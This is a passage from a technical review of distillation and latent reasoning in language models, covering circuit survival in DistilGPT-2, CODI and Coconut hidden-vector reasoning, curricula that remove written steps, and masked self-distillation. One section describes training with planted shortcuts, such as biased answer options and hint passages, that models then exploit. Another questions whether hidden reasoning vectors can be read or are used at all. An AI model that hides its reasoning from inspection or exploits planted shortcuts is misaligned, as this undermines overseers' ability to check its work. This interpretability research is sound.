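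Haskins and Adams matched heads by their attention patterns, and some of their results also fit the list of copied layers. Head 11 in GPT-2's layer 4, which attends to the preceding word, matched head 11 in the student's layer 2. Head 2 in the student's layer 5 loosely matched one of GPT-2's name movers. This student head would have started as a copy of head 2 in GPT-2's layer 11, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka also list as a name mover.

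The student may therefore have started with several of the heads that its teacher uses for names, but it still can't do the task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for name movers among the 20 student components that contributed most to the answer, and none of the matches attended selectively to the right name. This search didn't depend on matching layer numbers, so it is better evidence than the patching that the last step is missing.

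### Does compressibility decide what survives?

The paper's abstract says its findings demonstrate that "circuit compressibility governs mechanistic survival under distillation". The discussion more cautiously calls compressibility a candidate explanation that needs testing on more circuits and model pairs. That is more reasonable, since the evidence comes from two tasks and one pair of models. The explanation also risks being circular, because the paper gives no way to measure compressibility before distillation, so the only sign that a circuit was compressible is that it survived.

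The positions of the heads don't explain why the two tasks turned out differently. By Faumi and Sumanathilaka's count, the student lacks 19 of the 26 heads for names and four of the six for years, and both circuits extend into GPT-2's last layers. The copied layers don't explain the difference either, since the student would have started with 15 of the 26 heads for names, but only two of the seven heads and two of the four MLPs in Hanna and colleagues' circuit for years.

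A more useful measure might be the number of steps that must happen in order. The longest chain in the names circuit has four steps: one head marks the word after the first "John", a second uses that mark to recognise the repetition, a third steers attention away from "John", and a fourth copies "Mary". Six layers have room for four steps, so the chain's length doesn't explain the failure by itself.

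DistilBERT also shows that the names task doesn't need 12 layers, since it has only six. In Haskins and Adams' tests, it had a logit difference of 3.69 on names, against 5.27 for its teacher, BERT. However, DistilBERT reads text in both directions and may use a different method.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with a single layer, two attention heads and no MLPs on a symbolic version of the task. It was right every time. One head mainly supports both names, while the other mainly supports the right name and opposes the wrong one, so the wrong name roughly cancels when the model adds their outputs:

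(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

With only one head, the model gave the two names equal probability. Adhikari's task has only 60 possible sequences, built from six names in a fixed format, and the model trained on all of them. The result shows that a very short path exists for this format, but not that a small model would develop one when trained on ordinary text.

A simpler explanation is that DistilGPT-2 is a weaker language model in general, since its perplexity is about 50% higher than GPT-2's on both collections of text. On names, it is therefore not an example of a student that matches its teacher by a shorter path. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that perplexity failed to reveal the collapse. Perplexity couldn't have shown which ability was missing, but a 50% increase was a clear sign that the student had lost some ability.

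The two tasks also differ in how much a partial failure lowers the score. A student that retrieves the start year imprecisely can still put most of its probability on valid endings. On names, a student that detects the repetition but fails to steer attention away from "John" may wrongly choose "John". Scores could therefore differ sharply even if distillation had damaged both circuits similarly.

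As with the digit task, small models trained without a teacher would help separate the effects of depth and distillation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) applies both tasks to the Pythia models at many points in training, so researchers already have a suitable method.

### A high alignment score for a student that fails

Haskins and Adams found the same failure on names. On 100 prompts, GPT-2 had a logit difference of 3.26 and DistilGPT-2 had −0.29. They conclude that DistilGPT-2 can't do the task reliably. On a larger set of 500 prompts, they report a gap of 3.70 between the two models and an average of 1.31 across them, which implies about 3.16 for GPT-2 (1.31 + 1.85) and −0.54 for DistilGPT-2 (1.31 − 1.85).

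The two studies describe the student's internals differently. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report a complete collapse, while Haskins and Adams find that several heads keep their broad structure but the name mover attends much less to the right name. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a head can keep the general shape of its teacher's attention pattern while losing the preference for one name over the other that the task requires.

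Haskins and Adams' alignment score, which combines the similarity of matched components with how closely their importance agrees, is 0.918 for this pair on names, even though the student fails the task. That is higher than the 0.880 for BERT and DistilBERT, although DistilBERT gets the task right.

One likely reason is that the score compares each head's average activation over all the prompts. The names vary from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes much of the information about which name a head carries. Two heads can have similar averages even if only one of them copies the right name. A developer who used the score only to choose between students of similar accuracy, as Haskins and Adams recommend, would already have rejected DistilGPT-2 for this task.

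## A student that reasons in hidden vectors

DistilGPT-2 has a shorter path than its teacher because it has fewer layers. A student can also keep all its layers but stop writing out its steps. CODI, a training method from 2025, trains a model to produce six vectors instead of writing out its reasoning. Liang and Pan, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), trained small CODI models on arithmetic sequences with known intermediate states, then looked for those states inside the models. They usually found every state on problems of two or three steps, but found only the last one or two on longer problems. They argue that this can be a reasonable shortcut, because some arithmetic makes the earlier states irrelevant.

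### One network in both roles

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same network as teacher and student. Given a question, the network learns to write out the steps and the answer as the teacher, and to produce six hidden vectors before answering as the student. A language model normally turns its final activation into a token, which becomes its next input. In the CODI student, a small extra network instead converts the final activation into a vector, which becomes the next input. Each vector takes another pass through all the layers, so the student can still do many operations in sequence.

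Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_align

The first loss is for the teacher's written steps and answer, and the second is for the student's answer. The third compares the network's activations in its two roles, at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"):

L_align = (1/M) Σₗ | h_teacher,ₗ − h_student,ₗ |

Here h is the activation at layer l, and M is the number of layers. The teacher's activation is a fixed target, so this loss pulls the student towards the teacher. By the time it reaches that token, the teacher has processed all of its written steps, so its activation should reflect them. The student's six vectors are not matched to any teacher activation. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the same feature in this family of methods, where the ordinary training loss applies only to visible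 tokens.

Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's text. That step contains the final result, so the teacher could copy it without using the earlier steps. When they included that step, a GPT-2 student's accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

They also tested the students on three other datasets. SVAMP contains simple problems with small variations, GSM-Hard contains GSM8k problems with much larger numbers, and MultiArith contains multi-step problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

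| Model and training | GSM8k | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written steps | 44.1 | 41.8 | 9.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 43.7 | 42.9 | 9.9 | 92.8 |
| GPT-2, answers only | 19.1 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama 1B, written steps | 61.6 | 66.7 | 15.6 | 99.3 |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 55.6 | 61.1 | 12.8 | 96.1 |
| Llama 1B, answers only | 30.9 | 44.1 | 7.1 | 70.9 |

With GPT-2, CODI slightly outperforms written steps on all three out-of-distribution tests. Shen and colleagues suggest that the student overfits less because it has no exact text to imitate. The larger Llama model does worse with CODI than with written steps on every test. With CODI, it reaches 90% of its written-steps accuracy on GSM8k but 82% on GSM-Hard, so larger numbers may be a particular weakness. These tests show that CODI students can handle some new problems, but they were not designed to expose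 a known shortcut.

### Two steps and two routes

Word problems rarely have a single correct sequence of intermediate results, so Liang and Pan used a task that does. Each input is a number from 1 to 49, and each state depends on the previous one:

s₁ = x₁, and s_t = (s_{t−1} · x_t + 1) mod 50

A two-step problem has three inputs. For 6, 9 and 8, the intermediate state is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which is 5 modulo 50, and the answer is 5 × 8 + 1 = 41. The standard model has three layers with two attention heads each and trains on 2,500 examples of each length. There are 117,649 possible three-input sequences, so the student can't succeed by memorising them.

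The logit lens and linear probes both recovered the intermediate state from the hidden vectors. Probes could barely recover the last input from those vectors. They recovered it almost perfectly from the marker after the vectors, and with about 85% accuracy from the token just before the answer. Several attention heads at that token attended directly to the last input. The student therefore seems to compute the intermediate state in its hidden vectors, retrieve the last input separately, and combine the two just before it answers.

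Activation patching supports this account. Liang and Pan took problems the student had answered correctly, doubled one input modulo 50, and copied activations from the original run into the altered one. Patching the early hidden vectors recovered all of the lost accuracy after they altered the second input, but none after they altered the last. For the last input, accuracy recovered when they patched the token before the answer. Blocking the routes reduced accuracy to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from picking one of 50 states at random.

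On three-step problems, the first intermediate state usually appears early in the hidden vectors and the second near the end. In a minority of runs, only the second is readable. The two-step and three-step students therefore mostly follow the same steps as the written solution without writing them out.

### What disappears from four steps on

In problems with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two. In a seven-step problem, for example, the fifth intermediate state appeared early in the six vectors and the sixth appeared late, but the first four did not appear. The last input still took its direct route. Patching the hidden vectors restored some accuracy after a change to an earlier input, and generally restored more when that input came later in the sequence.

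The same pattern appeared in problems of 31 steps. Students with 1 to 20 vectors behaved in much the same way, as did students with two to seven layers and up to eight heads. The results for different numbers of vectors suggest that the pattern doesn't arise because six vectors are too few for so many states.

The missing states don't prove that the student took a shortcut, because an exact method may also skip them, as when digits are added in pairs. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1, then multiplying by 3 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 30 and adding 4. A student that combined the two updates this way wouldn't need to compute the state between them.

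A readable chain is also not a sign of accuracy. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer network on answers alone, with no hidden vectors, and could read every intermediate state in its activations on five-step problems. They could read almost none in a five-layer version. Yet the three-layer network was right 25.8% of the time on problems of all lengths up to 31 steps, while the CODI student was right 44.0% of the time.

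### When earlier states stop mattering

Liang and Pan base their explanation on the fact that multiplication modulo 50 can merge different states. Suppose the current state is either 7 or 12 and the next input is 10. Since 7 × 10 + 1 = 71 and 12 × 10 + 1 = 121, both states become 21 modulo 50, and nothing later can depend on whether the state was 7 or 12. Modulo 53, a prime number, the same update gives 18 and 15, so the two states remain different.

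In general, an update by x sends exactly d states to each state it can reach, where d = gcd(x, m) is the greatest common divisor of the input and the modulus. If d is 1, every state goes to a different one, so the update is a permutation. When the modulus is prime, every input from 1 to m − 1 gives a permutation, so none of these updates merges two states.

The revised paper extends this to any sequence of functions f₁, …, f_T on a finite set of states. The number of states that a function can output is the size of its image, and

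|image of f_T ∘ … ∘ f₁| ≤ the smallest image of any single fₜ

Once a function has reduced 50 possible states to 10, later functions can't bring the number back to 50. If all the functions are permutations, the whole sequence is one too, so two different starting states always lead to different answers. Changing any one function also changes the answer if the old and new versions give different results for the state they receive.

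With random inputs, merges are common for most moduli that aren't prime. Let u be the share of inputs that give a permutation. The chance that the last k updates are all permutations is uᵏ. For modulus 50, u is 20/49, or about 0.41, so on average fewer than one update separates the most recent merge from the answer. Liang and Pan conclude that the answer depends mainly on a compressed summary of the early inputs and on the last few updates. That would make it sensible for the student to keep only late states.

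This explanation is limited because most merges erase very little. An even input that isn't a multiple of 5 merges the states into 25 pairs that still lead to different results. An earlier state becomes irrelevant only when the product of all later inputs is a multiple of 50, which takes about ten updates on average with random inputs. In a four-step problem, the early inputs therefore usually still affect the answer. A student that gets such a problem right must have used them somehow, even if no early state is readable.

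The time to erase a state closely matches the accuracy results. The second column below is calculated from the arithmetic, assuming random inputs. The accuracies are percentages from Liang and Pan, over all lengths up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Average updates to erase a state | Written steps | CODI | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| 45 | 8 | 100.0 | 67.1 | 39.9 |
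| 42 | 9 | 100.0 | 66.4 | 35.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |
| 44 | 15 | 97.3 | 34.2 | 18.4 |
| 49 | 16 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| 46 | 45 | 93.6 | 16.7 | 5.9 |
| 41 (prime) | never | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 43 (prime) | never | 28.7 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 47 (prime) | never | 90.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |

The accuracy of both CODI and the network trained on answers alone falls at every step as states take longer to erase. For the modulus 46, just over half of the inputs merge states, but nearly all of those merge only pairs, and CODI does little better than on the primes. Accuracy seems to depend on how soon the distant past stops affecting the answer, rather than on whether updates merge states at all.

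We would expect that pattern if the students track only recent inputs. This rule is exact when later inputs have erased the effect of everything before them, but unreliable otherwise. If the students use it, the missing early states are partly a legitimate compression and partly a shortcut. The accuracy figures can't prove that they use it, but they rule out an exact method at modulus 50, where CODI gets more than half of the problems wrong.

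The results on prime moduli also don't rule out a short exact path. Liang and Pan call these tasks incompressible because no part of the history can be dropped. Updates can still be combined in pairs, which is how Liu and colleagues get logarithmic depth, so 31 updates would need only five rounds. A student with three layers and six vectors has more sequential steps than that, although its layers may be too narrow to represent all the combined updates. Training didn't produce such a solution. Written steps did well on two of the three primes but reached only 28.7% on the third, 43, so even the teacher's method is sometimes hard to learn.

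### A test with arbitrary functions

Modular multiplication has special structure, so the revised paper tests the same idea with functions that lack it. Liang and Pan built libraries of eight random functions on 50 states. Some were permutations, and the others could output from 1 to 49 different states. Each problem gave a starting state and a list of functions to apply in order. The library stayed the same in training and testing, so the student had to learn what each function did and then apply the functions in new sequences.

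On problems with two to four functions, the students computed the intermediate states in order, even when all eight functions were permutations. Patching on problems with two or three functions confirmed that the hidden vectors carried those states to the answer. On problems with seven or nine functions, only the last intermediate state was readable if the library contained functions that merge states. If every function was a permutation, not even that state was readable. The difference between primes and other moduli therefore has a counterpart in functions with no arithmetic structure.

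Problems with five functions complicate the explanation. Students kept the complete chain of states when none of the eight functions was a permutation, kept only the last state with a mixture, and lost the chain altogether with permutations alone. If students dropped early states because those states no longer mattered, they should have dropped them first with the library that had the most merging, but they dropped them last there. Liang and Pan attribute this to difficulty, since merging makes the problem easier and lets the student follow every step for longer. On that reading, a student falls back on keeping only the last state when it can't manage the full chain, and merging determines whether the fallback works.

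### Which part of the training matters

CODI's alignment loss is the part most like distillation, since it trains the student's activations to match the teacher's. Liang and Pan trained students without this loss on 31-step problems modulo 50. The last intermediate state was still readable, and a head still carried the last input directly to the answer. When they also removed the teacher's loss, so that the network never learned to write steps, the state was no longer readable.

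In this task, the internal path seems to come mostly from sharing weights with a network that learns to write its steps, so a student with separate weights from its teacher might not acquire it. Shen and colleagues found something similar on GSM8k. A separate student trained against a fixed teacher scored 27.1%, compared with 42.2% when the student also learned to write steps itself.

The alignment loss had a much larger effect in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where removing it cut accuracy from 43.7% to 24.5%. The two results are compatible, because Liang and Pan checked which states remained readable, while Shen and colleagues measured accuracy. A student could follow the same general path but make more mistakes. The tasks and models also differ, so the importance of the alignment loss may depend on the problem.

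### Inputs that would expose a short memory

Liang and Pan tested their students on random sequences of the lengths used in training, so they did not test them out of distribution. The theory suggests an easy way to do so, using sequences made only of inputs that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Modulo 50, each of these inputs gives a permutation, so nothing is erased and every input matters to the answer. An exact student would do as well on these sequences as on any others, while a student that tracked only the last few inputs would do much worse.

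Random training data contain very few long sequences of this kind. Seven such inputs in a row would occur about once in 500 tries. A student could therefore ignore inputs from far back in the sequence with little increase in training loss, like the student that adds only the first two digits.

### Readable vectors and useful vectors

Evidence from ordinary language models is another reason not to rely on readable states alone. Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's hidden vectors on GSM8k problems it had answered correctly. The expected intermediate results appeared among the top five decoded tokens 97.1% of the time for problems with one such result, and 75.0% of the time for problems with three. They took this as evidence that CODI's reasoning is interpretable.

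*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) checked whether the same pattern appears in models that don't reason this way. One control replaces the hidden vectors with fixed tokens learned in training, so no result can pass from one vector's output to the next one's input. Expected intermediate results were readable more often in this control than in CODI, though the control was much less accurate. In every model, the readable results also followed the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps.

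They then removed the hidden vectors at test time. The models all started from GPT-2, and the tasks were GSM8k and ProsQA. In ProsQA, a model follows a chain of links between categories. The comparison includes Coconut, an earlier method that replaces written steps a few at a time with hidden vectors during training. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, vectors removed |
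|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

CODI's vectors clearly help with arithmetic, although the student gets a quarter of the problems right without them. On ProsQA they make no difference. A model may switch to another method when its vectors are missing, so Aswal and colleagues also patched the vectors from one question into a run on another. On ProsQA this restored none of the original answer, which suggests that the model doesn't use its vectors there even when it has them. On GSM8k, patching all the vectors restored more of CODI's and Coconut's original answers than patching any other part of the input.

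The Coconut model trained with mixed stages did better on arithmetic when its hidden vectors were removed. Its training included examples from other stages, some of which probably had few vectors or none, so it may have learned to answer well without them. The results of removal tests also depend on the examples used in training.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports interventions on single vectors in CODI and Coconut models with up to 4 billion parameters. Aswal and colleagues summarise the result as uneven effects that often reach beyond the next step, which doesn't fit a simple chain where each vector feeds only the next. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), correct answers correlated with shorter and simpler paths through the vectors in CODI, but with more activity in Coconut. Easy questions might produce both short paths and correct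 answers, so the CODI correlation isn't evidence that shortening a path makes the model more reliable.

### Adversarial tests of Coconut

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report the most negative results in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, which tested Coconut on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced the hidden vectors a model produced for one multiple-choice question with those it had produced for another. The swap barely changed Llama 3's accuracy, from 60.9% to 61.0%, but swapping written steps instead lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. The other three models lost 38 to 50 percentage points when written steps were swapped and at most 3.4 when hidden vectors were.

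Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the model reasons elsewhere. That is probably right for the questions they tested. But the models had learned to use hidden vectors on logic puzzles, while the swap test used MMLU, a broad exam on which many questions require knowledge more than multi-step reasoning. Aswal and colleagues show that models trained with the same method can depend heavily on their vectors for one task and not use them for another.

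A second set of experiments used training data with planted shortcuts, as Wu and colleagues did with images. In one experiment, option C was the right answer to about 75% of the training questions. After this training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers on a balanced test were C, compared with roughly 30% after ordinary training.

The other experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Zhang and colleagues preceded each training question with a passage that was about the correct answer but did not state it. The trained model was right almost every time when the test questions had such a passage, but only 13% of the time without one. When the passage was about a wrong answer, its accuracy was close to zero. A model trained without the passages scored a little over 60% in all three conditions.

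These models evidently learned the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show that hidden vectors made them more likely to learn it, because Zhang and colleagues did not give the same biased training to a model that writes its steps. They point out that errors caused by the passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, when the model still wrote all its steps, to nearly 100% from the second round on, when hidden vectors began to replace those steps. But the second round also doubled the model's practice on the biased data, which could have caused the rise without hidden vectors.

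## Students trained to answer without writing their steps

CODI's six hidden vectors give a student six extra passes through its layers before it answers. Other training methods omit these, so the student has only one pass through its layers, plus one further pass for each token of the answer. Students trained this way can be almost perfect on problems like the ones they were trained on, but they often fail when the problems change.

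### Removing written steps a few at a time

The standard method is the curriculum in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). It first trains a model to write its working in full. It then removes the working from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, as training continues.

Their example is 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 48 + 360 = 408. They write all numbers backwards because this makes the digits easier to predict, so the working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4". The next stage omits the first 8, the one after that omits the 4 as well, and so on until only the answer is left. If x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the tokens of working, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens removed so far, the loss is

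L = −log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

For multiplication, Deng and colleagues removed eight more tokens of the written steps with each pass through the data. The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take up 246 tokens, so removing them all takes about 31 passes through 808,000 examples.

Each removal suddenly changes the model's task, which can make accuracy collapse. Deng and colleagues reduced the problem by resetting the optimiser's running statistics after each removal, and by removing extra tokens from about 2% of the examples, which gives the model early practice at the next stage. Without either measure, accuracy on seven-digit numbers fell to zero and never properly recovered. Even with both, one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed solved the task and the other failed.

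The table gives percentages of correct answers for GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer model. GSM8k is the set of school mathematics problems that Shen and colleagues used to test CODI.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Distilled hidden states | 97 | 10 | – | – | 20 |
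| Gradual removal | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 | 30 |

The third row shows an earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). A teacher learns to write its steps, a second network learns to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone, and the student answers using those predictions. Gradual removal is simpler and did much better on five-digit numbers. Training on answers alone got fewer than a third of the problems right even with four-digit numbers.

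There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also has only 12 layers, far fewer than the steps in the written working, but many of those steps don't depend on one another, so a network can compute 12 × 4 and 12 × 30 at the same time. But Deng and colleagues tested each model on numbers of the same length as its training numbers, so 99% accuracy doesn't show that the model has learned an exact method, or that it could multiply a nine-digit number by a five-digit one.

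The method helped less with word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 51% on GSM8k after gradual removal, compared with 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored 31%, 28% and 74% under the same three conditions, so gradual removal barely helped. GPT-2 scored 43.7% with CODI's hidden vectors, well above its 30% after gradual removal. This suggests that CODI's extra passes are useful, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 still needed some of its written steps. When it kept part of them, it was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as with all of them.

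### Wide networks, deep networks and prime numbers

Tsilivis and colleagues applied the same curriculum to tasks whose intermediate states are known exactly. Most were counters, which add a list of numbers modulo n, with the running totals as the written steps. They also used the six possible rearrangements of three objects, which are harder to combine because the order matters. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order.

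The experiments used four-layer transformers and lists of 15, 20 and 25 inputs. The models were trained on the final state alone, on all the states, or with states gradually removed. Each setting had 30 runs, and a run counted as a success if the model was right more than 95% of the time. Training on the final state alone failed. Training on all the states worked well, and gradual removal often produced networks that were perfect on new lists drawn in the same way as the training lists, even for the rearrangements.

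Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether a network replaces its written steps by doing one step in each layer. If it did, 25 steps would need about 25 layers, and deeper networks would do better. They compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers on a modulo-7 counter with 25 inputs. They made the shallower networks wider to keep the number of parameters about the same, and repeated the comparison at 5, 12 and 20 million parameters. Extra width helped more than extra depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly. On some counters, a single layer was enough.

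This is good evidence that the successful networks don't carry out the written steps one after another. They must combine many inputs at once, as in the shallow solutions that Liu and colleagues proved possible.

Counters with a prime modulus were the hardest. Networks learned to work without written steps less often with moduli 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16, and widening the networks helped less with primes. Liang and Pan's CODI students also struggled with primes, but the explanation there was that multiplication merges states when the modulus isn't prime. That can't apply here because addition never merges states.

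Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a different reason, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number from 0 to 11 is fully determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, so a network can add modulo 12 by handling the two remainders separately. To add 7 and 9, for instance, it adds the remainders for 3 (1 + 0 = 1) and for 4 (3 + 1 = 4, which becomes 0). The only number from 0 to 11 with remainders 1 and 0 is 4, which is 16 modulo 12. In general, if n is a product of powers of different primes, they prove that a transformer can run the counter with a number of layers proportional to log T and a width proportional to

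p₁^v₁ + p₂^v₂ + … + p_k^v_k

For 12 this sum is 4 + 3 = 7, while for 11 it is 11. A network that needs less width may also need fewer examples, which would make 12 easier to learn.

Tsilivis and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and one of their own results counts against it. The sum is 9 for 14 and 8 for 15, as the conjecture requires, but 16 is a power of a single prime, so its sum is 16. Networks learned 16 more easily than 11 or 13, even though their sums are smaller. The paper's theorem gives only a sufficient width, so a more compact solution for powers of 2 may exist, but the present argument doesn't explain why 16 was easier to learn.

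### Inputs with unusual totals

Tsilivis and colleagues trained the models on lists in which each number was equally likely. For the out-of-distribution test, they used lists whose totals were biased away from the usual range. Models that wrote out every state did almost as well on these lists as on ordinary ones. Models trained by gradual removal succeeded much less often, even when they were perfect on ordinary lists.

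In two runs with 25 inputs, one modulo 3 and one modulo 4, out-of-distribution accuracy also kept falling during training as Tsilivis and colleagues removed more of the written steps. A developer who checked only in-distribution accuracy would have missed this decline. Adding layers improved out-of-distribution accuracy for the modulo-2 counter, but deeper networks were still weak out of distribution for modulo 3 and modulo 5.

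They attribute this to the network having to take a remainder over more than two numbers at once, which it can't learn reliably from evenly drawn lists. For example, a modulo-3 counter that writes each state only adds two numbers between 0 and 2, and it practises all nine combinations constantly. A model that adds all 25 inputs at once must convert a total between 0 and 50 into a remainder. About 95% of its training lists have totals between 17 and 33, so it gets almost no practice with a total of 45. Liu and colleagues' parity networks had the same weakness with counts that were rare in training.

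These networks therefore don't meet Tsilivis and colleagues' definition of internalization, which requires agreement on every input. The networks had learned only part of a shallow method that would be exact if learned in full.

An alternative to the curriculum is to train a model on examples with different amounts of working and tell it how long its answer should be. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments, a single model trained this way could either answer at once or write out every state. A developer could use immediate answers for routine inputs and written steps for unusual ones, if the system could tell the two apart.

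### What the parity theorem proves

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that gradual removal can produce an exact method. In their theorem, the input is a string of d random bits and the answer is the parity of k of them, but the training data do not identify which k. With 25 bits, 12 of which matter, there are about 5.2 million possible sets. Gradient-based training has difficulty learning the right set from answers alone because the parity of any wrong set is uncorrelated with the right answer, so a nearly right set scores no better than a completely wrong one.

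The written steps make the search much easier. They are the running parities of the bits that matter:

z_t = x_{i₁} ⊕ x_{i₂} ⊕ … ⊕ x_{i_t}

Suppose the string is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and only the first, third and fourth bits matter. The running parities are 1, 0 and 1, and the last one is the answer. In the first stage, the model learns that the first running parity equals the first bit. When training removes that step, the model must produce the second running parity directly, which means finding one more bit. Each stage adds one bit to those already found, so the model never has to search all the combinations.

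The network in the proof is a simplified transformer with one layer, whose final output is

f(x) = σ( Σⱼ Wⱼ xⱼ )

The function σ equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones, with straight lines in between. If the weight W is 1 for each bit that matters and 0 for the rest, the output is always right. The theorem is that training finds an exact compression with high probability, meaning a network that gives the right parity for every possible string. The number of training steps and examples needed grows only polynomially with d.

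But Tsilivis and colleagues fixed σ in advance, so the network never has to learn how to turn a count into odd or even. They believe the networks in their experiments fail to learn this kind of conversion properly, and that this is why they make mistakes on unusual totals while the theorem guarantees perfect accuracy. The proof also uses simplified attention and rounds the weights to whole numbers after each stage, although training worked without rounding in their tests. The theorem therefore shows that written steps can guide a network to a method it would be very unlikely to find from answers alone, but not that an ordinary transformer will learn that method exactly or that the same would happen with other tasks.

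The researchers also tested an ordinary two-layer network on 25-bit strings in which only 12 bits mattered, with 10% of the training answers wrong. They gave it the running parities as extra inputs and gradually replaced these with zeros. The network learned the task this way, but direct training failed.

### Hiding part of a teacher's reasoning

In these experiments, a model replaces its own written procedure with a faster one. Tsilivis and colleagues distinguish this from distillation into a different class of model. A smaller student may lack the capacity for a method that its teacher could learn. *Masked Distillation*, by Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, describes a direct test of this. The teacher is Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that writes long reasoning, and the student is a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion. The student learns to produce the solution with 0, 100 or 1,000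 tokens of the teacher's reasoning. The tasks are GSM8k and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The abstract gives no results.

A longer paper by the same researchers and Jaya Adithya Pavuluri tests a related method, mostly on models that are copies of their teachers. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, have Qwen3-4B reason about a problem in writing, then give the teacher copy the first part of that reasoning along with the question. The student copy gets only the question. Training reduces the reverse KL between the two, measured on responses y that the student writes:

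L = average over x and y of Σ_t KL( p_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, z_hidden, y_<t) )

Here z_hidden is the part of the reasoning given only to the teacher. The teacher continues from the end of that part, so the student learns to start partway through the reasoning. If z_hidden is all of the reasoning, the student learns to go straight to the solution.

One of the tasks is graph colouring, where the model must colour ten points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The training graphs have 18 lines and need three or four colours. A harder test uses graphs that have 30 lines and need six colours. Kalwar and colleagues also trained students simply to imitate the teacher's text with the first part of the reasoning cut off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for students trained on graph colouring, including on GSM8k, which was not part of that training.

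| Reasoning hidden | Imitation: familiar graphs | Denser graphs | GSM8k | Reverse KL: familiar graphs | Denser graphs | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.7 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 87.0 |
| 70% | 94.2 | 52.7 | 68.5 | 97.5 | 79.5 | 87.7 |
| 50% | 95.1 | 60.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 | 75.5 | 90.8 |
| 30% | 94.1 | 58.5 | 82.2 | 95.8 | 71.1 | 89.6 |
| 0% | 95.4 | 55.9 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 46.7 | 92.6 |

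The teacher scored 91.9% on familiar graphs and 45.4% on denser ones with its written reasoning switched on. The same model scored 29.2% and 13.7% with written reasoning switched off, the student's setup before training.

The student that learned by imitation with all the reasoning hidden is an example of a short path that works only on familiar problems. It wrote about 68 tokens, barely enough for the answer, and coloured 88.7% of the familiar graphs correctly. On denser graphs it did slightly worse than before any training. On GSM8k it answered no problems correctly and kept writing until it reached the token limit.

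The reverse-KL student with all the reasoning hidden kept its ability on GSM8k but never learned to colour graphs. Its colouring accuracy was already so low that it barely fell on denser graphs. Hiding between 30% and 70% of the reasoning worked best, producing students that beat their teacher on both kinds of graph while writing much less.

Kalwar and colleagues credit the reverse-KL students' better generalisation to learning from their own responses. That may be right, but the imitation students also trained for much longer, taking 30,000 steps compared with 200, and at ten times the learning rate. With 16 problems in each step, they went through the whole training set at least 48 times, while the reverse-KL students saw at most 3,200 problems. Some of the damage to the imitation students could come from training for too long on one narrow task.

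In separate experiments, they trained students on GSM8k itself. With all the reasoning hidden, a student scored 91.4%, close to the teacher's 94.2%, and wrote about 300 tokens instead of 2,300. But 300 tokens are enough to write out steps in the solution itself, and the model had already scored 86.1% with about 260 tokens before training. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, the student scored 17.8%, no better than its 18.9% before training and far below the teacher's 61.1%. A student trained with 30% of the reasoning hidden scored 54.4%.

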